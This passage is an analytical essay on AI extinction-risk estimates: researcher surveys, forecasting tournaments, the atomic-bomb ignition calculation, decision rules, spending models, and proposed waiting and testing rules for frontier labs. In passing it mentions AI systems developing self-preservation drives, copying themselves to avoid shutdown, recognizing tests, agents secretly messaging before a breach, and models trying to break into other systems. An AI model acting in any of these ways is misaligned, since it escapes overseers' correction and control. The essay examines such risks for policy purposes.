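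Who is surveyed can matter more than anything in the questionnaire. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on this topic, asked a nearly identical question before anyone had spoken, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. Opinion also varies with where researchers work. In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more doubtful of explosive growth in AI than people at the big companies were, although 20 of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

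*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the first of the three AI Impacts questions. Counting these models as 241 more experts would be a mistake because they learned from much of the same text, including reports of what human researchers told AI Impacts.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts did not publish the results of its 2024 survey until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the group's 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. Alexander argued against the theory of a corporate plot by citing the 2024 survey's finding that over half of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. He adds that 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

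If over half gave at least 10 percent, the median was at least 10 percent, double the famous figure. How much researchers' answers changed depends on which version of the question Alexander is summarizing, because the words he quotes occur in all three versions from 2023. If he means the one about losing control, their answers may have hardly changed, since over half had already given at least 10 percent that year. If he means one of the others, concern rose noticeably. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today, which is plausible after the mathematics and the breaches of 2026, but the survey can't confirm it because its respondents answered two years ago.

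Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey in which over half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Their answers don't show how likely they think extinction is, since a cautious person might want a slowdown at a risk of 1 percent and someone who expects AI to cure cancer might oppose it at 10 percent.

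### What a median of 5 percent can hide

IFLScience called 5 percent the "mean prediction", when it was the median and the mean was 16.2. The difference is more than a technicality.

If 49 of 100 researchers think the risk is 0.1 percent, 49 think it is 30 percent, and two think it is 5 percent, the median is 5 percent. A newspaper could then report that "researchers put the risk at 5 percent" even though 98 of them think that number is badly wrong. The mean is about 15 percent, which none of them believes.

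A few missing replies can also change such a median greatly. It falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent if three of the worried researchers are too busy to reply, and rises to 30 percent if three of the unworried ones are. The mean stays between 14 and 16 percent in both cases.

The real answers were less neatly divided, since plenty of researchers do write 5 or 10, but a mean three times the median is a sign that a minority gave very high numbers. Grace and colleagues also found that many individuals were torn. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that surpasses people were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Neither camp can fairly cite a single number as the view of "the experts."

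### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. The survey asked how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

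The table gives average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in the first row means AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
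| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation, the part of the argument from misalignment that LeCun attacks most often. They disagree much more about whether the off switch will work and whether present methods will lead to AGI. So the typical skeptic in this sample doesn't rule out machines that want to survive, but probably thinks they are a long way off and that people could stop them.

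Field also reports that 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Concerned researchers like to quote this kind of figure, but 43 percent of the same sample agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Unless different people skipped different questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and also gets too much of it. But the 77 percent are then not all concerned researchers, meaning people who think extinction is likely enough to demand action now.

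Field's most discussed finding is that the least worried participants knew the least about AI safety. In the survey, 63 percent of the whole sample and 70 percent of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (His abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which can't be right if his table is correct, because the table implies that 37 percent knew at least a little about it.) A third had no real knowledge even of the alignment problem.

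There is only weak evidence that skeptics would worry if they did the reading. Only 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work. They knew the terms and worried a great deal, as one would expect of people who chose that career. Similarly, people who can define the astrological term "trine" are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, because those who think it is nonsense don't study it. Unfamiliarity with technical terms is also normal. Forty-one percent of respondents had no real knowledge of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, and the safety researchers were less familiar with such topics than their colleagues.

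However, Field's result does weaken skeptical opinion as evidence that experts have considered the arguments for risk and rejected them. If a researcher has never encountered the argument that most goals give a machine reasons to resist shutdown, his low estimate of the risk is a first impression, not a judgment on that argument.

### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has twice tried long exchanges between informed people. Such exchanges should bring their views closer together if knowing the arguments were enough to make people worry.

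From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 were superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecasters, so on the long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer.

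The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. The gap remained after months of discussion. Recruitment may explain some of it, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, looked for experts partly through organizations that work on existential risk, where people worried about AI are common.

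*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second, smaller and more intense attempt, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. Half were experts who feared AI, and the other half were skeptics, nearly all of them superforecasters. In April and May 2023 they read each other's arguments, questioned outside specialists and looked for the sources of their disagreement. Neither side moved much toward the other. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12 percent. The study was later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025).

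The skeptics were paid to take the case for worry seriously and had heard it from people who believed it, so ignorance does not explain this result.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 point.

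The small effect is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it may seem. Suppose the evaluators announce such a finding, and both sides agree that it is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. A person who had put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent should raise it to 56 percent, and a person who had put it at 0.12 percent should raise it to 0.6 percent. Both have interpreted the evidence in the same way and become more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55.

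The skeptics and the concerned participants had different starting points. The skeptics began with the fact that species as numerous and adaptable as ours rarely disappear within a century, and that big changes tend to take longer than enthusiasts expect. They therefore wanted very strong evidence before accepting a high probability. The concerned participants began with the view that creating something more intelligent than ourselves is dangerous unless somebody shows that it is safe. Neither starting point came from AI research, so more AI research could only partly resolve their disagreement.

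Most of the disagreement vanished when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or in human well-being. The median skeptic gave a probability of 30 percent and the median concerned participant 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out how high the skeptics' figure is. People who give very different answers about 2100 may mainly disagree about speed, as the believers in "normal technology" and their opponents do.

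### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the near future, and by 2025 the institute could score many of them. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. The first three rows are benchmarks that test AI on competition mathematics, exam questions in 57 subjects and comprehension of long texts. The last row is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

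| Result by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Across all scored questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were and how much they worried about extinction.

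A newer panel of experts has also been surprised. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked it how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, such as Navier–Stokes, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. An AI model solved Navier–Stokes the following year.

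These misses are a reason to trust superforecasters less about the pace of AI, and so to distrust low extinction estimates that depend on slow progress. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent surely depended on it in part. But the experts did well only by comparison, and their success was in predicting test scores, not the goals of machines or people's ability to stop them.

### Numbers without a method

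Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case against using such estimates in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They describe three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth by calculating its orbit. When neither method is possible, people have to use their judgment.

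Forecasters can't calculate the probability of extinction from AI from past cases, because there is no record of any species building a machine more intelligent than itself. They can choose whichever comparison suits them, such as new technologies, none of which has killed everyone, or encounters between a dominant species and its weaker relatives, many of which ended in extinction. No theory yields a number either, which leaves what Pinker called moods with decimal points. Carlsmith's six steps organize the judgment, but every figure he multiplies is itself a judgment.

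Defenders of forecasting can cite superforecasters' record as proof that judgment can work, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one can check whether this skill on ordinary questions extends to rare events. For example, one forecaster might give each of 100 unlikely disasters a 1 percent chance, while another gives each 0.01 percent. The chance that none of them happens is about 37 percent if the first forecaster is right and about 99 percent if the second is. So if none happens, the record favors the second forecaster by less than 3 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. No one has nearly that long a record of forecasting the end of humanity.

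This objection seems to me correct about precision, and nothing in the surveys answers it. 

The same objection applies to low numbers. Neither LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent nor the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is based on a count of past cases or derived from a theory. Someone who finds Hubinger's 10 percent absurdly precise should feel the same about a claim that the risk is one in ten thousand.

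### Can anything prove the forecasts wrong?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, called the belief in AI catastrophe unscientific and asked what its testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it.

Some forecasts deserve this criticism. Irving's 50 percent has no date, so no number of safe years could refute it. Williams gave a date, but his forecast applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If governments pass even a modest law in the next three years and everyone survives, he can say the condition didn't hold.

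But the claim that AI will not end humanity is no easier to test, since nobody would be left to record its failure. People can test the premises instead. The argument from misalignment will be weaker if models reliably accept correction as they become more capable, even when they could avoid it, and stronger if they resist more. Skeptics and concerned researchers can each say in advance which results would change their minds and by how much.

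The participants in the 2023 collaboration named events that would change their estimates, which answers Andreessen in principle. But their answers also give him some support, because hardly anything they could think of that might happen by 2030 would have changed their estimates much, and this was true of the skeptics too.

### An unreliable number is not a low number

Even if expert estimates are worthless, it doesn't follow that there is little to worry about, though people often draw that conclusion. If the surveys carry no information, readers have to judge the risk from the arguments and the other evidence, which may support a probability higher or lower than a survey figure such as 5 percent.

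Doubting an expert's estimate can raise our own. Suppose an expert says 5 percent, and we think the true figure is equally likely to be 5 percent, ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of 0.5, 5 and 50 is 18.5 percent. But this result depends on how we expect the expert to be wrong. If we think there is a 90 percent chance that the whole idea is confused and the risk is practically zero, and a 10 percent chance that the expert is right, the average is only 0.5 percent. The experiment with the lightning example gives us reason to worry that estimates are far too high, but the benchmark forecasts give us reason to worry that they are too low, at least about how soon dangerous systems could exist.

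The surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. Thousands of researchers, most with no special interest in the subject, declined to put the risk of extinction near zero. Their answers make it untenable to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. That was easy to say before 2016, and AI Impacts gives this as a main reason for running the surveys. The results also make it hard to maintain that the field expects doom. AI Impacts treats the probabilities more cautiously than many who quote them, describing the answers as rough guesses that call for more careful analysis rather than action on the exact numbers.

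## The atomic-bomb ignition calculation: how much weight a worst case deserves

Someone who distrusts every published estimate of AI risk still has to decide what to do about a disaster whose probability nobody knows. Manhattan Project physicists faced this kind of decision during World War II, when they asked whether the first atomic bombs they were building might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

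The physicists were worried about nuclear fusion, not ordinary fire. An atomic bomb heats the surrounding air so much that some nuclei may collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if fusing nitrogen released enough heat to make the nitrogen next to it fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet.

It is hard to tell how seriously the physicists took this. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately, but it worried Arthur Compton, another senior physicist. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, and his colleagues took this as a joke. The flash lasted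 longer than James Conant had expected, and he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the best-known calculation in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from the reaction than it loses, so they compared the rates of gain and loss. The wartime reasoning was probably similar.

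Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so Konopinski and his colleagues made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, including that nuclei react whenever they touch. Hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of the energy escapes instead of heating more air. These losses were greater than the energy the reactions released at every temperature, and about 1.6 times as large at the most dangerous one.

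No bomb of the time could have come close to that temperature over a large enough volume. Konopinski and his colleagues considered a ball of air 57 meters in radius. By their figures, heating it to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The calculation was reassuring because it needed only an upper limit on the reaction rate, not the true rate. It also applied to bombs that nobody had designed yet. It produced a ratio of energies, not a probability, though people often quote odds. dev.ua reports that Compton put the chance at slightly less than one in three million, while Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, gave three in a million, about nine times as high. Neither number comes from the 1946 report.

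The report ends less confidently than it begins. Its last paragraph calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, did that work and ruled out a spreading reaction in the air or the oceans. They found that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the water contains.

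### Why nobody can do the same for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release extremely powerful systems. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he did so himself and put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. He and three students call the probability of losing control of such a system the "Compton constant".

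Companies would help by publishing a number and the reasoning behind it, because other people could then look for mistakes. But Tegmark's 90 percent has much weaker support than the physicists' result. Worried and unworried physicists in 1946 accepted the same theory of how hot matter behaves, and experiments had tested much of it. They could put pessimistic values into the equations and see that the air still wouldn't ignite.

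AI researchers have no agreed theory for predicting a system's goals from its training, or for predicting from its intelligence how likely it is to defeat humanity. Their conclusions therefore depend mostly on what they assume about the things they don't know, and will range from doom if they always assume the worst to safety if they always assume the best.

Some parts of the problem are easier. RAND could estimate how much farmland nuclear fallout would cover, but not whether an AI would want to launch the weapons. Developers can also test a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and that more research was needed. The 1946 report ended much like this. But unlike the physicists' argument, which covered any bomb, the tests covered only one model under the conditions the testers tried.

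### When the reassuring argument is wrong

Physicists can make serious mistakes even with a good theory. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it produced 15 (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). Their model of the explosion wrongly left out one kind of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

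Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, draw a general lesson from cases like this. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is right. If X is the disaster and A means that the reassuring argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

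Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a million, but we think there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 5 percent if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total is about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so checking the argument would help much more than refining the expert's figure.

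A 1 percent chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research which estimated that if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, they would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100. They also discuss a 1999 safety study of an American particle collider, in which physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error.

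The case for the collider's safety had a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Nick Bostrom spotted this five years after the collider started running, but their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

That outcome points to the main weakness in using the formula. A safety argument can be flawed even when there is no danger, so the risk given a flaw might be tiny. If we replace the 5 percent in the example with one in 100,000, the total falls to about 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the risk given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate, and for AI it is what skeptics and concerned researchers disagree about.

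The formula is still a problem for a skeptic who bases an extremely low probability on one argument. If LeCun's claim that engineers will include good safeguards has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk is 5 percent in that case, the total risk is at least 0.5 percent. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If the argument that slow progress will keep us safe also has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1 percent of the time, and the total falls to about 0.05 percent. But the two arguments might fail together, since a sudden jump in AI's abilities would leave less time to build safeguards.

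Confident predictions of doom have the same problem. Suppose a pessimist thinks extinction is 99 percent likely if the argument from misalignment is sound. If there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 percent risk of extinction even then, the total risk is about 80 percent. Tegmark and the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it at roughly 90 percent or more. A pessimist who accepts the 99 and 5 percent figures can reach that total only by putting the chance of a flaw at no more than about one in ten, which is very confident for a long argument about machines that do not exist yet.

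### Rules for choosing

Governments and companies have to make decisions even without good probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big bang, low bar* points out that this is common in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on.

Suppose an AI company has just finished a powerful new model and must decide whether to wait 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Waiting would delay some new medicines, and 100,000 people would die as a result. It would also give researchers more time to find problems, which would lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people.

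The expected-value rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best total. By this rule, the company should wait if doing so lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000, because the 100,000 lives lost by waiting are one eighty-thousandth of the world's eight billion people. Waiting would be well worth it for a reduction of one in 10,000, which would save 800,000 lives on average, but not for a reduction of one in a million, which would save only 8,000. The rule gives a clear answer only to someone who already has the probabilities.

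Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It seems ideal when nobody knows the odds, and Compton's remark about the Nazis was close to it. If waiting made extinction impossible, a company following maximin would wait, no matter which medicines it gave up. But waiting only makes extinction less likely, so the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin doesn't favor either option. When it does favor one, it can be absurdly cautious, since a person who followed it would never cross a street to buy lunch if there was food at home.

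Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid anything that might be dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects them because doing nothing can also be dangerous. In his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he defends a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators should take special care to prevent them even without reliable probabilities, but should also consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. A homeowner reasons similarly when paying $1,200 a year to insure against losses that average $800 a year.

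Under Sunstein's principle, the company might wait even if its best guess was that the delay would lower the risk by one in 100,000. That would save 80,000 lives on average, fewer than would be lost because of the delay, but the company might accept the difference to guard against a catastrophe. The answer could change if a more reckless competitor would take the lead during those 90 days. The principle seems the most sensible of these rules for AI, though it doesn't specify how much extra loss to accept or how plausible a catastrophe has to be for it to apply.

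### What economists would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the expected-value approach to work out how much spending the danger would justify. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). He also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying home, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

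In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in a single event ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar would do less. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, nearly the share Americans spend on health care, every year for the ten years. This would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the answer changes when he changes one assumption at a time.

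| Assumption | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Every row except the last leaves out people who haven't been born yet, so the case for spending does not depend on caring about the distant future. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

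Jones had to assume how much spending reduces the risk, and this is the weakest part of his model. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, and there may not be enough good researchers to use trillions of dollars a year. His results support spending much more than the world does now if the money can be used well, but they don't show that it can be.

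The probability still matters. If the initial risk is 0.1 percent and the other assumptions stay the same, optimal spending in the model is zero. By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even on LeCun's low estimate, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. However, they represent his view with probabilities of 0.01, or 1 percent, while his published figure is below 0.01 percent. They also assume that the payment would make a good outcome certain. Someone who accepts LeCun's published figure can therefore accept this kind of economics and still refuse to pay.

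### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a problem with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill 100 billion billion people. Even if you think there is only one chance in a million billion that he is telling the truth, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, so under the expected-value rule, you should hand over the wallet. If you assign a lower probability, he can make up for it by threatening to kill more people.

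The argument-failure formula seems to make this worse, because it discourages us from giving anything an extremely low probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance that the physicist had made a mistake was far greater. Suppose the estimate had a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster if it was flawed was one in a million. Multiplying gives one in ten billion, which is less than one expected death among eight billion people. But if we also count ten million billion people who might live in the future, the expected loss is a million lives, and almost any unusual experiment starts to look unacceptable.

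Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils and probably for magic wallets, but it works less well for AI. People have proposed specific ways AI could kill everyone and specific ways it could save lives, and there is no reason to think these cancel out exactly.

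*Big bang, low bar* replies more simply that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. If the risk really is 5 percent, worrying about it is no more giving in to the mugger than buying fire insurance is. But this won't convince a skeptic who thinks the risk is tiny, and survey answers are too weak as evidence to settle the matter.

Another version of the objection holds even if the risk is 5 percent, because a precaution's value depends on how much it lowers that risk. At $10 million per life, a project with a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction is worth $80 million. Nobody can tell such a project from a useless one, so anyone with a clever story could ask for the money. The best protection is to ask for evidence that a measure has an effect. OpenAI could show, for example, that ordinary instructions and software sharply reduced its model's attempts to break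 into other systems. A proposal without comparable evidence shouldn't get $80 million just because extinction would be terrible.

### Worst cases on the other side

Precautions can have terrible consequences too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he counts losing such benefits as a harm of not building AI.

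About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from a 0.4 percent chance of killing everyone alive. By that count, a year's delay would be worth it only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Halving deaths immediately is a generous assumption, since clinical trials take years. Many of the people saved would also be old, while extinction would kill children too and prevent all later generations. But the example shows why a small reduction in risk doesn't justify an arbitrarily long delay.

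Jones found something similar in 2024 when he studied whether to develop AI at all. If AI only makes people richer, they should accept little risk, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. If AI also makes them live much longer, fairly large risks can be worth taking, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life.

Precautions could also concentrate power. Allowing only a few trusted companies to build advanced AI makes an accident by a careless developer less likely, but it also gives those companies, or the government that controls them, enormous influence over everyone else. Amodei worries that if democracies stop building advanced AI, authoritarian states will have the most powerful systems.

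Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin raised this problem in a dispute with Scott Alexander in November 2026. Alexander had opposed the idea that AI companies' employees should quit and warn the public. He wanted to preserve the option of letting the companies that care most about safety build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) thinks this amounts to openly trying to dominate the world, because both plans rely on one group being sure that it is the good one. He is right that good intentions are a poor safeguard, since nearly everyone who seeks power claims to have them. But if some company is going to build the technology anyway, it still matters which one builds it first.

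### The cost of false alarms

If a warning of a 10 percent danger is accurate, the disaster won't happen nine times out of ten. If people treat each of those times as proof that the experts were wrong, they may ignore the next warning, even if it is much better founded. They may also have paid for precautions they didn't need.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks this happened in 2023 and 2024. He complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. He says it was already clear then that a backlash was inevitable. His company's interests might lead him to prefer moderate critics, but the political reaction of September 2026 suggests he was at least partly right about how people respond to alarming language.

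False reassurance can also destroy trust. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater bomb test might ignite the ocean, but he was more afraid that the public would find out scientists had relied on flimsy evidence. He thought people might then turn against science as a whole.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Other physicists were scornful, but his article seems to have prompted Weaver and Wood's study. He was wrong about the danger, and the alarm used up little more than some time and paper. If governments had responded by shutting down every nuclear power station, the same mistake would have been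 very expensive.

### Waiting, testing or stopping

The precautions proposed for AI raise the same question about how much of a burden they would be. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an outline for a law that would apply only to the most advanced developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes the proposed law's five rules. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor.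 They also could not pass certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has already voluntarily adopted a 14-day period. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may delay it further.

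A waiting period causes fairly little disruption because the company can keep using the model for everything else. Customers and doctors looking for new treatments can still use it, and safety researchers can study it. If a new generation normally takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent and a 90-day wait by about 50 percent. The main drawback is that competitors who don't wait may catch up. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which helps explain why he wants a law for the longer period.

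The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that it takes six more generations for AI to escape human control. Waiting 14 days each time would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. Waiting two to three months each time would postpone it by 12 to 18 months, which is better but still only a delay unless researchers use the time to solve something. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than slow down a little. He also thinks a company that might destroy the world has a duty to stop whether or not its competitors do.

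The Hugging Face breach supports his complaint about the shorter period. OpenAI staff first saw agents exchanging messages about seven weeks before the attack. A two-week wait could easily have ended before anyone understood the problem, and a 60-day wait would have been long enough only if someone had investigated.

Testing instead lets governments save expensive precautions for the models that seem to need them. Suppose 5 of the next 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Regulators would stop about 14 models, about ten of them false alarms. That is much cheaper than stopping all 100. But one dangerous model would get through, which is unacceptable if a single one is enough to kill everyone. The real detection rate might also be lower than 80 percent, because models are getting better at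 recognizing tests.

A general pause would stop that last model too, if everyone obeyed it. It would also delay whatever good the other 95 might do, and governments would have to make sure nobody was secretly continuing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Whether a pause is justified depends on how much danger would remain under the less burdensome rules. If testing and waiting would leave a 5 percent chance of extinction and a one-year pause would cut that to 4 percent, the pause would save 80 million lives on average, more than the 30 million lost to the pause in the earlier example. If testing and waiting would leave only a 0.1 percent chance, even a pause that eliminated it would save just 8 million lives on average.

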